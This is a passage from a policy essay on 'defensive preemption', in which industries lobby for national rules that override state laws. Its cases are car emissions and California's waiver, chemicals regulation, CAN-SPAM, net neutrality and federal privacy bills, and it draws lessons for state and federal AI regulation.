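But influence may differ between the two levels. In *Capture and Governance at Local and National Levels*, Bardhan and Mookherjee model elections in which informed voters judge policies and uninformed voters respond to campaign spending funded by a lobby of rich citizens. The parties choose policy as if the weight on rich voters were α + ℓχG. Here α is the share of the rich who are informed, ℓ is the share who contribute to the lobby, χ is how well campaign money wins votes, and G is the party's chance of winning.

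Each of these can differ by level. Voters may know more about national politics, and a national lobby may be harder to organise, both of which make local governments easier to capture. But national parties can move money to the districts where it buys the most votes, which makes influence cheaper in national politics. Local races may also be less certain, which gives a lobby less reason to fund the dominant party. The net effect is ambiguous. Bardhan and Mookherjee (2002) add in *Relative Capture of Local and Central Governments* that power-sharing between parties, as in coalition governments, limits capture at the national level.

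In the worked example, Congress was the lenient venue by assumption, and Bardhan and Mookherjee give no general reason to expect this. If Congress would instead pass the strict rule, at a cost of 60, and the states would pass only the weak one, at a cost of 20 plus 15, the same firm would defend states' rights.

Ruta, in *The allocation of competencies in an international union*, examines how lobbies affect which powers a union of countries takes on. A lobby's influence can rise or fall when a decision moves to the union, so lobbying can lead to too much centralisation or too little. A firm close to its own government may resist a move to Brussels, even if a strict rule is likely at home, because it would have to compete with lobbies from every other member country. This is the opposite of the prediction in the worked example. Redoano (2010), in *Does Centralization Affect the Number and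 Size of Lobbies?*, also finds that centralisation has an ambiguous effect on lobbying, using a model of two jurisdictions. Earlier research had concluded that centralisation reduces lobbying because a central government must weigh more varied interests.

These explanations imply different behavior when the threat of state rules fades. A firm that wants a national rule only because it fears state rules should lose interest once state bills stall. If it keeps pushing, it probably either expects the threat to return or thinks it has more influence in Congress than in the states.

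## Car emissions and chemicals: when industry asks for national rules

American carmakers are the best-documented case of defensive preemption. In the early 1960s they resisted emission standards at every level of government. By 1967 they wanted federal standards, as long as these replaced state standards. Since then, several companies have changed sides again, some more than once.

### Why carmakers accepted federal standards

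A 1959 California law required health officials to set limits on exhaust, and over the next decade the state wrote the country's first vehicle emission standards, according to the Congressional Research Service's *California and the Clean Air Act (CAA) Waiver* (2025). Carmakers could treat this as a California smog problem until other states also began to consider rules.

*Toward a Theory of Statutory Evolution* (Elliott, Ackerman and Millian, 1985) explains the industry's reversal by how carmakers ranked the possible outcomes. They preferred no regulation to a single federal standard, and a single federal standard to a different one in each state. Once several states seemed likely to act, carmakers could no longer avoid regulation, so they asked for a federal standard. The developer in the earlier numerical example switches for the same reason. The article makes a similar argument about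 soft coal producers. It also argues that environmental groups were too poorly organised in the mid-1960s to have won these laws themselves.

In 1965 Congress gave a federal department the power to set vehicle standards, and in 1967 it barred the states from setting their own. The National Academies trace the 1965 decision mainly to testimony about the trouble differing state standards would cause manufacturers. That fits the theory, but the testimony came from a federal health official, so Congress may have accepted the argument for uniformity on its merits as well as under industry pressure.

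In *A Positive Political Economic Theory of Environmental Federalization*, Johnston (2014) offers a rival explanation for federal pollution law in general: older, heavily developed states were already moving to regulate, and national minimums on air pollution imposed costs on the less developed states that competed with them. This explanation fits factories better than cars. A state may fear that regulating its factories will drive them to a laxer state, so it wants a federal minimum. It has much less to fear from regulating the cars sold within its borders. In that case the manufacturers want federal rules, preferably ones that states cannot exceed.

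The carmakers' lenient national rule did not last long. They had correctly predicted what the states would do, but they did not foresee that three years later, in 1970, Congress would order cuts of about 90% in the main exhaust pollutants within roughly five years. Elliott, Ackerman and Millian attribute this to President Nixon and Senator Edmund Muskie, a likely opponent in the next election, competing for credit for protecting the environment.

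### How the settlement works

The 1967 law and later amendments created an arrangement that is neither a plain floor nor a plain ceiling:

1. Federal law bars states from setting emission standards for new vehicles. They may still regulate how people use vehicles already on the road.
2. California may ask the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) for a waiver. The agency holds a hearing, takes comments and must say yes unless it finds one of three defects: California was arbitrary in judging its standards to be at least as protective overall as the federal ones, it does not need them to meet "compelling and extraordinary conditions", or they are inconsistent with the federal act's own requirements, which cover matters such as feasibility and lead time.
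3. Another state with an approved air quality plan may adopt California's standards without asking the EPA. Its standards must be identical to California's, and carmakers must have at least two years' notice.
4. No state may do anything that would force carmakers to build a "third vehicle", different from both the federal and the Californian one. FindLaw's *New motor vehicle emission standards in nonattainment areas* reproduces the clause.

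Only California can get a waiver, because it alone had adopted such standards before March 30, 1966. Early drafts in Congress would have preempted all fifty states. California's delegation negotiated the exception by pointing to the state's unusual pollution and its record as a pioneer. One member called the state a laboratory for the rest of the country.

The settlement limits how many sets of standards a carmaker faces, but not how strict the second set, California's, can be. By 2025, 17 states and the District of Columbia had adopted some of California's standards. Together with California, they accounted for 39.7% of new light vehicle registrations and 25.4% of new heavy vehicle registrations, by California's own estimate.

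This caused little conflict for four decades. California has made more than 100 waiver requests since 1967, and the Congressional Research Service counts one denial, in 2008, and one withdrawal of a granted waiver, in 2019, both concerning greenhouse gases.

### Climate rules and the timing of federal action

In 2002, California passed the first state law requiring cuts in greenhouse gases from cars. Carmakers sued, and a federal judge rejected their challenge in December 2007 (Dorf 2007, *The EPA Versus the Department of Transportation*). Three months later, the EPA refused the waiver California needed to enforce the law.

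DeShazo and Freeman, who named defensive preemption theory, drew on this period to show that state climate laws led both industry and environmentalists to turn to Congress sooner. The usual reasons for a federal floor don't fit climate change well, because one state's emissions cuts barely change its own climate. But a few states can't do much alone, and DeShazo and Freeman expected states with strict rules to want the costs spread more widely.

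The argument is mostly about the timing of the federal rule. Its form depends on what the strongest interest groups want, the nature of the problem, and which regulatory tools suit the regulated firms. Greenhouse gases do the same damage wherever they are released, so environmentalists had less reason than usual to object to emissions trading, which industry liked because it was cheaper. The article therefore predicted that Congress would choose a trading scheme.

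For cars, the prediction about timing came true without action by Congress. In May 2009 the Obama administration announced national greenhouse gas standards for model years 2012 to 2016. Carmakers agreed to drop their lawsuits, and California agreed to treat cars that met the federal standards as meeting its own. The EPA granted California's waiver the next month. The carmakers got uniform national standards, but these were about as strict as California's.

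### The split of 2019 and what followed

In August 2018 the Trump administration proposed to freeze the standards at 2020 levels and end California's authority to regulate greenhouse gases from cars. Carmakers disagreed over whether to support the proposal.

| Date | Ford, Honda, BMW, Volkswagen and Volvo | General Motors (GM) and Toyota |
| --- | --- | --- |
| July 2019 | All but Volvo reach a deal with California | Stay out of the deal |
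| October 2019 | No change | Join a lawsuit in support of the federal attempt to end California's authority |
| August 2020 | All five sign final agreements with California | No change |
| November 2020 | No change | GM leaves the lawsuit, 20 days after the presidential election |
| February 2021 | No change | Toyota leaves the lawsuit |
| 2022 | Ask a court in June to let them defend the restored waiver | Recognise California's authority, GM in January and Toyota in August |
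| 2025 | Their trade association seeks to defend the waiver's revocation | Lobby for relief from California's rules |

The companies that settled got a weaker standard than the Obama rules. They promised to cut emissions by 3.7% a year nationwide through model year 2026, rather than nearly 5%, and California accepted this in place of its own rule. They also avoided having to redesign their cars if a court or a new president restored California's authority. The deal carried some risk. The Justice Department opened an antitrust investigation into the first four companies but dropped it in early 2020.

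GM, Toyota and the others on the federal side said that the industry needed one national standard. GM did badly on the first part of the test proposed earlier, whether an actor keeps to its preferred level when control changes hands. The case for uniformity was as good after Joe Biden's victory as before it, but Washington was now likely to write a different rule. GM's chief executive, Mary Barra, said openly that the company changed sides because its plans for electric cars now matched those of California and the president-elect.

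On a more charitable reading, GM wanted uniform rules throughout and changed only how it pursued them. A carmaker that cares only about uniformity might support a joint deal when Washington and California are cooperating, as in 2009, and support ending California's authority when they are in conflict. California had also given carmakers a reason to recognise its authority, since from late 2019 it planned to buy state vehicles only from companies that did so.

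The events of 2025 make it harder to see the carmakers' switches as a consistent policy, although the rule had changed by then too. California's newer regulation required 35% of a carmaker's sales to be zero-emission vehicles or plug-in hybrids in model year 2026, and 100% by 2035. A company could have sincerely accepted the state's right to regulate in 2022 and still disliked this rule, but that would better explain asking California for a delay than asking Congress to take away the waiver.

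The five companies that settled early were more consistent, at least until 2022. When they asked to defend the waiver that year, they said in a joint statement, reproduced in the Governor of California's *ICYMI* (2022), that they had "stood with California in 2020". In 2025 their trade association, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, took the other side, but it has many members, so its position is weak evidence of what Ford or Honda wanted.

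### The revocation of 2025 and where the waiver stands

The EPA's 2019 withdrawal of the waiver lasted less than three years before the Biden administration's EPA restored it in March 2022. Opponents of the waiver then turned to Congress. The Congressional Review Act lets Congress cancel a recent agency rule by a simple majority, without the 60 votes usually needed in the Senate. The agency may not reissue the rule in substantially the same form unless Congress passes a new law allowing it. For a carmaker, this route offered a repeal that was nearly as easy to get as an agency decision and much harder to reverse.

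The Congressional Review Act lets Congress cancel agency rules, but the EPA had always treated California's waivers as orders. In February 2025 the agency reclassified three of them as rules and sent them to Congress. The Government Accountability Office and the Senate's parliamentarian both concluded that the act did not apply to the waivers. The Senate voted to cancel them anyway on May 22, and President Trump signed the resolutions on June 12, ending California's authority to enforce its 2035 phase-out of new petrol cars and two sets of rules for trucks.

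California and ten other states sued the same day. Their main claims, according to the Climate Litigation Database's *California v. United States*, are that the EPA exceeded its powers by relabelling the waivers and that the resolutions violated the Congressional Review Act, the separation of powers and the Tenth Amendment. The act restricts judicial review, which is an obstacle for the states. At a hearing in February 2026 the judge said that some of the claims faced "a significant challenge", according to Law360's *State of California et al v. United States of America et al*. In July the Ninth Circuit appeals court ruled that three groups representing carmakers or dealers may join the defence of the revocation. The case was still pending in early November.

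Corn growers, whose crop is used to make ethanol, also asked to defend the revocation. Jones Day's *Active Battle Over the California Clean Air Act Waiver Continues* (2025) reports that in June 2025 the Supreme Court let several energy companies challenge an earlier waiver. Fuel producers gain nothing from uniform rules as such. They want people to keep buying fuel, so they would probably stop supporting federal authority if a federal rule required electric cars.

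In June 2026 the EPA tried the same method on four more waivers, including one from 2009. This time California won the first ruling. On September 2 Judge Beryl Howell ordered the agency to undo the step and accused it of asking the court to engage in "Orwellian doublethink" (Shepardson, 2026, *US judge bars EPA effort to send California vehicle emissions rules*). Her order also stops the EPA from giving effect to "other such reclassifications" (Howell, 2026). Later that month she ruled the same way about rules for ships and harbour craft.

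The administration appealed, and on November 4 senior Republican senators asked the appeals court to overturn the September ruling. By then the Senate had effectively run out of time to vote, according to *Republicans ask appeals court to overturn California EPA waiver ruling* (Shepardson, 2026). The Democrats had won the midterm elections the day before, so the next Congress is much less likely to cancel the four waivers from 2026. Those four survive while the appeal continues, but the three that Congress cancelled in 2025 are gone unless a court revives them.

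California's 2023 agreement with truck makers tested how far a voluntary commitment can replace a waiver. The main manufacturers promised to meet the state's truck standards whether or not it kept its legal authority to enforce them, in exchange for more flexibility and time. After the waiver was revoked, four of them (Daimler, International, PACCAR and Volvo's truck business) sued California, arguing that federal law now preempts its rules (*Daimler Truck North America LLC*). A business group is separately challenging the 2023 agreement, and in June 2026 a judge let the federal government join that suit, according to Mealey's *California Federal Judge Grants U.S. Intervention In Clean Trucks Suit* (2026).

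### The chemicals law of 2016

The chemical industry also accepted stronger federal regulation in return for limits on the states. The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 let about 62,000 existing chemicals stay on the market without review, and it required the EPA to choose the least burdensome restriction that would work. In 1991 a court threw out most of the agency's asbestos ban for failing to meet that requirement. In the four decades or so after the act passed, the EPA restricted only a handful of existing chemicals.

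States filled part of the gap. Several banned bisphenol A in baby bottles or restricted flame retardants, and Washington and Maine made companies report hazardous chemicals in children's products. In 2009 the American Chemistry Council, the industry's main trade association, published principles for a stronger federal law. Congress passed one in 2016, by 403 votes to 12 in the House and by voice vote in the Senate.

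The law gave the EPA a duty to evaluate existing chemicals, deadlines for doing so and industry fees to help pay for the work. It also dropped the least burdensome requirement. In exchange, it limits the states one chemical at a time:

- While the EPA evaluates a high-priority chemical, states may not bring in new restrictions on the uses that it is studying. This pause ends when the agency finishes or misses its deadline, which is three years with a possible six-month extension.
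- If the EPA finds no unreasonable risk, or issues its own restriction, states may not restrict the same uses because of the same risks.
- State restrictions from before April 22, 2016 survive, and so does action under older state laws such as California's Proposition 65, which requires warnings about toxic chemicals.
- States can still require reporting and disclosure, and can apply for waivers.

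Environmental groups disagreed about this bargain. The Environmental Defense Fund worked for the bill, while the Environmental Working Group criticised it as too weak. Both positions make sense if the groups expected different things from the EPA. A state that gives up the power to act on a chemical gains if the EPA then restricts it properly, and loses if the EPA finds little risk or writes a weak rule.

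The chemicals case is weaker evidence for defensive preemption than the early history of car standards is. State laws were one reason for the industry's change of mind, but retailers were also dropping products, public trust was low, and the European Union had adopted a much stricter law in 2006. The limits on the states have also mattered less than both sides expected, because the EPA is slow. By the end of 2024 it had issued final restrictions on only ten chemicals under the new law, five after full risk evaluations and five under a faster procedure for toxic chemicals that persist and build up in living things. States were still free to act on most other chemicals.

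### Do states compete standards down or pull them up?

In a race to the bottom, each state relaxes its rules because it fears losing investment to laxer neighbours, and all end up with weaker rules than they want. If states behave this way, state law is no threat to industry, and firms should want to keep decisions at the state level.

Konisky (2007), in *Regulatory Competition and Environmental Enforcement*, tested the race-to-the-bottom theory using data on states' annual enforcement of federal air, water and hazardous waste law from 1985 to 2000. The models estimate whether a state's enforcement moves with that of the states it competes with for investment. A link alone does not show a race to the bottom, because states might also be copying stricter neighbours. The theory predicts that a state relaxes enforcement when its rivals are laxer but does not tighten it when they are stricter.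 Konisky found that states respond to one another, but their responses do not follow this pattern.

Konisky and Woods reached the opposite conclusion in a later study, *The Environmental Race to the Bottom, Revisited*. They examined 35 years of state enforcement of surface mining and air pollution law and found the asymmetric pattern in both. For mining, it was stronger under Republican presidents. The two studies overlap only on air pollution, where the later one deserves more weight because it covers more than twice as many years. Konisky's survey of state officials, *Regulator Attitudes and the Environmental Race to the Bottom Argument*, also found that regulators are sensitive to how their decisions affect industry.

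Some states nevertheless seek control to be stricter. Chang, Sigman and Traub (2007), in *Endogenous Decentralization in Federal Environmental Policies*, studied when states took over running federal water pollution and hazardous waste programmes, and found that states that preferred more environmental protection did so sooner. All of this research concerns programmes backed by federal standards, so it cannot show how far states would go without them.

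The political scientist David Vogel described an opposite force, which he called the California effect, in *Trading Up* (1995). When a large, rich market sets a strict product standard, firms that want to sell there pay to meet it, and many then find it cheaper to sell the same product elsewhere. They also gain if their competitors must meet it too. In Vogel's main example, cars, other American states and eventually Congress moved towards California's standards. In the 1980s, German carmakers were more willing than their French and Italian rivals to accept strict European rules because they already built cleaner cars for the American market.

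Vogel's case studies and Konisky's statistical evidence mostly conflict less than they seem to, because a mine or factory can avoid a state's rules by locating elsewhere, but a carmaker must meet California's rules wherever it builds its cars if it wants to sell them there. Federal law also contributes a good deal to the California effect in cars by letting other states adopt California's standards but not set their own.

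### What carries over to AI

AI models are like cars in that a developer can't escape a rule on models sold in California by moving its headquarters to Texas. If it sells one version everywhere, a strict state rule will tend to raise standards across the country, and the developer will have the same reason as carmakers to want a national rule. Data centres are more like factories, because states compete to host them. A race to the bottom is therefore more plausible for rules on their power and water use.

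The California effect can be weaker for software, however. A developer can show a warning or switch off a feature for users in one state at little cost, whereas building a second engine is expensive. Rules on how a company trains or tests its most advanced models are harder to confine to one state, so the cost of differing rules is a more convincing reason for preemption for these rules than for others.

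Carmakers and chemical companies also conceded more than AI developers would under a ban on state AI laws alone. The 1967 car emissions law displaced state standards when a federal department already had the power to set its own. The 2016 chemicals law displaces state restrictions only on chemicals that the EPA has begun to examine, and it lets states act again if the agency misses its deadline. The ten-year AI moratorium that the Senate rejected in 2025 came with no federal power to set AI standards and did not depend on a federal review. It was closer to what carmakers obtained that year, when Congress removed California's emissions rules while the federal government was loosening its own.

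Proposals to give states waivers for AI cannot simply copy the car settlement. California got its exception because of smog in Los Angeles, a local problem. The EPA refused California a waiver in 2008 and withdrew one in 2019, arguing that climate change is not peculiar to the state. An agency hostile to state AI rules could make the same argument about the dangers of advanced AI. The requirement that other states copy California's rules exactly is also easier to enforce for cars, because regulators can measure grams of pollution per mile. Two states could adopt the same wording on testing AI models for dangerous abilities and still require quite different tests.

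Carmakers get two years' notice, but AI developers may release several generations of models in that time. Under a federal ceiling on state rules, a slow federal agency would therefore do more harm in AI than it does in car regulation, because states could not act on new risks while they waited for the agency.

States that prefer to negotiate directly with AI companies can learn from California's experience with truck makers. The truck makers promised to follow the state's rules whatever the federal government did, but two years later four of them were suing the state.

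## Spam, net neutrality and privacy: national law against state law

Internet businesses have at least as much reason as carmakers to fear one strict state. A carmaker knows where it ships its cars, but an email sender can't tell from an address which state the recipient lives in. Since 2003, American companies have sought national limits on how strictly states can regulate junk email, broadband and personal data. Email marketers got a limit from Congress in under three months. Broadband providers got one from a federal agency but lost it in court, and companies that collect personal data do not have one yet.

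Business groups favored federal ceilings on state regulation before the first of these disputes. In 1999 Senator Fred Thompson backed a bill to restrain federal preemption, and corporate lobbyists defeated it at the last minute. Nivola (2001), in *Does Federalism Have a Future?*, explains that companies had come to fear state regulators and tax collectors more than they feared a divided, gridlocked federal government. But the same gridlock may also keep Congress from passing laws that protect companies from the states.

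### CAN-SPAM: a ceiling in under three months

From 1998, California let companies send unsolicited advertising by email if they labelled it "ADV:" and gave recipients a way to stop it, according to FindLaw's *California’s New Aggressive Anti-Spam Law*. In September 2003 the state replaced this opt-out rule with an opt-in law, S.B. 186. From January 1, 2004, a marketer would need a recipient's direct consent, or an existing business relationship, before emailing advertising to a California address. Recipients could sue for $1,000 per message. Holland & Knight (2003) described the liability as strict, so good intentions would be no defence.

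Marketers had no reliable way to leave Californians off their lists. Lustigman, in *Can-Spam Highlights New Laws for 2004*, wrote that California's law threatened to end nearly all unsolicited commercial email nationwide. Archie (2003), in *Spam Gets Canned*, reports that marketers "aggressively lobbied" Congress to override at least the most disruptive parts before they took effect. Congress, which had considered dozens of spam bills without passing any, then passed the CAN-SPAM Act, which Lustigman called the "California Anti-Spam Disaster Relief Act". President Bush signed it on December 16, and it took effect on the day California's law was due to start.

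This is close to a textbook case of defensive preemption. More than 35 states already had spam laws, according to Dorsey's *New Federal Anti-Spam Law* (2004), so marketers had dealt with differing state rules for some time. They rushed to Congress when one state's rule became strict. Lobbying probably does not fully explain the result, though. Spam made up roughly 40% of American email in 2003, voters were fed up with it, and the Senate passed the bill 97 to 0. Marketers may have had more influence on the preemption clause and the timing than on whether Congress acted.

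CAN-SPAM lets a company email anyone until that person opts out, as long as the message is honest about its sender and subject and includes a working opt-out. The act overrides state laws that expressly regulate commercial email, except to the extent that they prohibit "falsity or deception". General state laws on trespass, contract or fraud still apply (Congressional Research Service, 2004). State attorneys general and internet providers can sue under the federal act, but ordinary recipients can't. The attorneys general had opposed the bill because they thought it had too many loopholes to enforce well.

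Courts disagreed for years about the scope of the exception for deception. In 2006 a federal appeals court held that Oklahoma could not punish trivial errors in an email. In April 2009 a federal court in northern California let the state's law on deceptive email stand, according to Orrick (2009). *CAN-SPAM Preempts California Spam Law* (Bronstad, 2009) reported that weeks later a Los Angeles judge ruled that federal law displaced it. A state appeals court upheld the law in 2011. The exception still matters to large retailers. In 2025 Washington's supreme court held that the state's law, which carries damages of $500 per email, covers misleading subject lines about how long a sale will last.

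There is little sign that CAN-SPAM reduced spam. The Federal Trade Commission told Congress in 2005 that less spam was reaching inboxes, but gave much of the credit to better filters. Alex Kigerl's 2009 statistical study found no observable effect on the amount sent. Appelman (2004) had predicted this in *New Federal Anti-Spam Law Sets Nationwide Standards for Commercial Email Messages*, calling the act a "toothless tiger".

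None of this shows that California's law would have done better. Much spam came from senders who hid their identity or worked abroad, and they would have ignored an opt-in rule too. The European Union adopted such a rule in 2002, and Europeans still got plenty of spam. California's law would mainly have stopped advertising from identifiable, law-abiding companies, which were the ones that wanted the ceiling. Choosing Congress clearly worked for them, because more than twenty years later they can still send a first message without permission. Carmakers benefited from their lenient federal standards of 1967 for a much shorter time.

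### Net neutrality: an agency that gave up its own power

Net neutrality is the principle that a broadband provider should treat all internet traffic alike, without blocking sites, slowing them or charging them for priority. Whether the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) can require this depends largely on how it classifies broadband. The FCC can regulate a "telecommunications service" much like a telephone network, but it has little power over an "information service".

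In 2015, the FCC classified broadband as a telecommunications service and adopted net neutrality rules. In 2017, under a Republican majority, it reclassified broadband as an information service and repealed nearly all of those rules. The same order barred states from imposing the repealed rules or stricter ones. Verizon and Comcast had asked for this ban.

In *Mozilla v. FCC* (2019), the federal appeals court in Washington upheld most of the repeal but struck down the bar on state rules by two votes to one. The FCC needed authority from Congress to preempt, and it could not rely on its authority over telecommunications services, because it had just decided that broadband was not one. It relied instead on two other arguments, and the majority rejected both:

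- The FCC argued that Congress had a policy of leaving information services unregulated. The majority replied that the passages it cited, such as a statement of policy and a definition, gave it no power over the states.
- The FCC argued that nobody can separate broadband traffic within a state from traffic between states, and that earlier cases let it override state rules in that situation. The majority held that those cases apply only where the FCC already has authority to regulate.

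The court concluded that where the FCC has no authority to regulate, "it equally lacks the power to preempt state law". Judge Stephen Williams dissented, arguing that Congress had let the FCC choose between the two labels and that a decision to regulate lightly means little if each state can undo it. His objection is serious because a provider may find it hard to run its network differently in each state. The majority essentially answered that Congress could solve the problem but the FCC couldn't do so alone.

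Under the doctrine, an agency that has authority over a subject can still displace state law with a lenient rule, as in the airbag case. The FCC had disclaimed its authority over broadband, and it probably has none over AI. The *Mozilla* court also left open whether a particular state law might conflict with a particular federal one.

California had passed the strictest state net neutrality law in September 2018. It restored the 2015 federal rules and banned some practices that those rules had not clearly banned, such as letting a company pay to exempt its own service from customers' data limits. The Justice Department sued within hours, and providers' trade groups followed. The state agreed not to enforce the law until the *Mozilla* case was over. In February 2021 the Biden administration dropped the federal suit, and a judge refused the trade groups' request to block the law. A federal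 appeals court upheld the judge's decision in 2022, using the same reasoning as the *Mozilla* court, and the trade groups dropped their challenge.

Both sides changed level several times:

| Date | Event | Broadband providers | Supporters of net neutrality |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2015 | FCC adopts rules | Sue the FCC | Back the FCC |
| 2017 | FCC repeals its rules and bars state ones | Back the FCC | Sue the FCC and turn to the states |
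| 2018 | California passes its law | Sue California; AT&T calls for an act of Congress | Back California |
| 2024 | FCC restores its rules | Sue the FCC | Back the FCC and want to keep state laws |
| 2025 | Appeals court strikes down the new rules | Win the case | Rely on the states |

AT&T's appeal to Congress fits the earlier worked example, because the company wanted a national law once the states had become a threat. Some officials also changed their position on overriding state law. In 2015 the FCC's Democratic majority tried to override state laws that restricted city-owned broadband, and Ajit Pai, then a commissioner in the minority, objected that the agency had no such power. Two years later, as chairman, he led the attempt to override state net neutrality laws. The switch suggests that his position depended on the expected result, but does not prove it, because the earlier case raised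 a different legal question about a state's control over its own cities.

The 2024 rules could have strengthened providers' case for preemption, because the FCC had again classified broadband as a telecommunications service and so regained authority over it. But the agency declined to override California's law, which largely matched its own rules. In January 2025 a federal appeals court in Cincinnati struck down the federal rules. The Supreme Court had recently told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear statutes, so the appeals court read the statute for itself and decided that broadband is an information service. The advocacy groups that had defended the rules chose not to ask the Supreme Court to review the decision.

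This ruling is harder to reverse than an FCC vote, because the next Democratic majority at the agency cannot simply reclassify broadband. The ruling also means that, under *Mozilla*, an FCC friendly to providers cannot simply bar state rules. California and several other states kept theirs. New York also requires providers to offer low-income households broadband for about $15 a month. A federal appeals court upheld that law in 2024, partly because the FCC had given up the power to regulate prices, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the providers' appeal.

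The providers' choice of the FCC therefore only partly succeeded. They face no federal net neutrality rules, and most states have none. But they cannot easily limit their compliance with a strict state's rules to that state. When California's law took effect in 2021, AT&T ended a sponsored data programme nationwide, explaining that the internet does not recognise state borders. Supporters of net neutrality lost the national rule they wanted, but kept more than they would have without going to the states in 2018.

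### Privacy: from a ballot threat to a national bill

In 2018 Alastair Mactaggart, a San Francisco property developer, collected enough signatures to put a privacy law to California's voters. Google, Facebook and several telecommunications companies had funded a campaign against it. Mactaggart offered to withdraw the measure if legislators passed a similar law first, which they did on the last possible day. The resulting California Consumer Privacy Act lets people see and delete the data a company holds on them and stop the company from selling it.

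Companies disliked the statute but preferred it to the ballot measure, because legislators could amend the statute by an ordinary majority but would have needed a supermajority to change the measure. Mactaggart learned from this, and in 2020 voters approved his second measure, which created a state privacy agency and allows only amendments that further its purpose.

Within months of California's 2018 law, the US Chamber of Commerce and large technology companies were calling for a federal privacy law that would override state ones. Crenshaw (2026), in *US Chamber Statement for Record on the SECURE Data Act*, writes that the Chamber has sought a national framework for more than a decade, which would put its support before California's law. The wider industry was less consistent. In 2015 the Obama administration published a draft privacy law that would have overridden state rules, and the Internet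 Association, whose members included Google, Facebook and Amazon, criticised it. No state then had a broad privacy law, so companies had less to gain from a federal override than they did in 2018. Their change of position looks much like the carmakers' in the 1960s.

### How Virginia became the model

Many companies had hoped for a federal law that preempted everything, Justin Brookman of Consumer Reports told Feathers and Ng (2022) in *Tech industry groups are watering down attempts at privacy regulation*. When it stalled, he said, they began to promote weak state laws instead. CPO Magazine explained the turn to the states slightly differently, saying that a federal law had come to look less likely to override state ones.

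Virginia is the best-documented case. Dave Marsden, the state senator who sponsored its 2021 privacy law, told Feathers and Ng that an Amazon lobbyist wrote the first draft. *Laboratories of Capture* (Zeng, Keesing and Sunderland, 2023) reports, from public records, that Amazon raised its political donations in the state from $27,750 in 2016 to $277,500 in 2020. Amazon, Google and Microsoft registered 17 lobbyists there for the 2021 session. Marsden relied on the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank with funding from technology companies, for neutral answers to technical questions.

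The law lets people opt out of the sale of their data and of targeted advertising. Companies must get consent to use sensitive data such as health information. They may decide what other data to collect, provided they disclose their purposes. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, so people cannot sue a company that ignores their rights.

Virginia's framework spread quickly. In 2021, The Markup's *Big Tech Is Pushing States to Pass Privacy Laws* identified 14 states with bills built on it or on something weaker. Feathers and Ng later counted 445 lobbyists and lobbying firms working for five large technology companies and two of their trade groups in 31 states that were considering privacy bills. The companies also fought stricter proposals. Citing confidential Amazon documents, Dastin, Kirkham and Kalra reported for Reuters that the company had killed or undermined privacy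 protections in more than three dozen bills across 25 states.

It is hard to know how much the lobbying changed. Without it, some of these states might have passed stricter laws, and others might have passed nothing. Marsden said of the Virginia bill that nobody else was "trying to write anything" and that privacy groups were "asleep at the switch". The groups replied that they lacked the resources to fight in every state at once. Connecticut's experience partly supports them. A 2021 bill failed there after technology, health and retail groups opposed it. The state passed a weaker bill the next year, which Consumer Reports backed only to prevent an even weaker one.

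### Why the federal bills stalled

The American Data Privacy and Protection Act of 2022 came closest to passing. It would have limited companies to collecting the data they needed for a permitted purpose and let individuals sue in some cases. In return, it would have overridden most state privacy laws. A House committee approved it by 53 votes to 2, but the House never voted on it. Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker and a Californian, said it did not guarantee the same protections as California's law. The state's new privacy agency voted to oppose any federal law that would displace Californians' rights.

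In 2024 the Democratic chair of the Senate Commerce Committee and the Republican chair of its House counterpart tried again with the American Privacy Rights Act. The bill would have overridden state laws even where they were stricter, such as Washington's on health data, according to *Federal privacy law highly unlikely in 2026* (Quinlan, 2026). The House committee called off a vote on the bill minutes before it was due to start.

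David Saunders, a privacy lawyer whom Quinlan interviewed, attributes some of these failures to lawmakers from California and other states that already had privacy laws. Preemption was one of several obstacles. In 2024, Republican leaders objected to letting individuals sue, and civil rights groups withdrew their support after the sponsors removed protections against discrimination. The disputes over preemption and lawsuits were linked, because representatives could more easily give up their state's law if individuals could sue under the federal one.

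### The SECURE Data Act

The newest broad federal privacy bill is the SECURE Data Act, which House Republicans introduced in April 2026. It would give people rights to see, correct and delete their data and to opt out of its sale, but no right to sue. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Contextualizing the Proposed SECURE Data Act in the State Privacy Landscape*, the bill is closest to narrow state laws such as those of Iowa, Utah and Kentucky. Kentucky's law follows the Virginia model.

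The bill would preempt any state law that "relates to the provisions of this Act", while the 2024 bill would have preempted only laws "covered by" its provisions. Suppose a state bans website designs that trick people into agreeing to share their data, and the federal law has no rule about such designs. Under "covered by", the state's ban has a good chance of surviving, because courts ask whether federal rules substantially take over the subject. Under "relates to", the ban would probably be preempted, because both it and the federal law deal with consent. Crenshaw faults the 2024 bill's wording because Congress would have had to write every state's requirements into federal law to displace them all, and states could still have passed new ones.

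Fitzgerald (2026), in *Testimony of Caitriona Fitzgerald*, opposes the bill on behalf of the privacy group EPIC and lists state laws it could displace, including those on data brokers, robocalls, data breaches and children's safety. The testimony contrasts the bill with eight federal privacy laws that let states set stricter rules. This contrast is slightly overstated, because one of the eight, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, also blocks state rules on several subjects.

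EPIC supported the 2022 and 2024 bills despite disagreeing with their preemption clauses, because it thought their rules were mostly stronger than existing state laws. It calls the SECURE Data Act worse than no federal law, because the act's rules are weaker and its preemption is broader. EPIC is open that its support for federal preemption depends on the rules that come with it. The advocacy group in the worked example behaves the same way.

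The Chamber's position is harder to classify because it wants a single national standard but also urges Congress to avoid the strict limits on data collection that Maryland adopted. Offering it Maryland's limits as a national standard that no state could exceed would show which it cares about more, but nobody has done so. The 2022 and 2024 bills combined stricter rules with weaker preemption of state law and a right to sue, so a business group could oppose them either because they were strict or because they were not uniform.

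Industry's work in the states has given it a new argument in Congress. Crenshaw points to 20 states with similar laws, backed by more than 2,500 legislators of both parties, as evidence of a national consensus. Fitzgerald replies that the laws are evidence of lobbying. Both could be right, since many legislators may sincerely support a bill that a company drafted. Either way, companies that help write weak state laws can later present them as the natural basis for a federal ceiling. Zeng and colleagues report that in Utah, an industry coalition's lobbyist said openly that the coalition hoped the state's model would reach the federal level.

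The state laws have moved away from what the industry wrote. Maryland took its limits on data collection from the failed federal bill of 2022, and Virginia has since banned the sale of some sensitive data. At a House hearing in June 2026, Kate Goodloe of the Business Software Alliance said that 21 of the 22 state laws shared a core structure but that about 30 amendments risked "unraveling" it (LaCasse, *US SECURE Data Act faces criticism during first hearing in Congress*). Constant amendments make compliance harder, which is a reason to want one national rule regardless of who wrote the original laws. They also make state laws stricter, which gives companies a second reason to want Congress to act soon.

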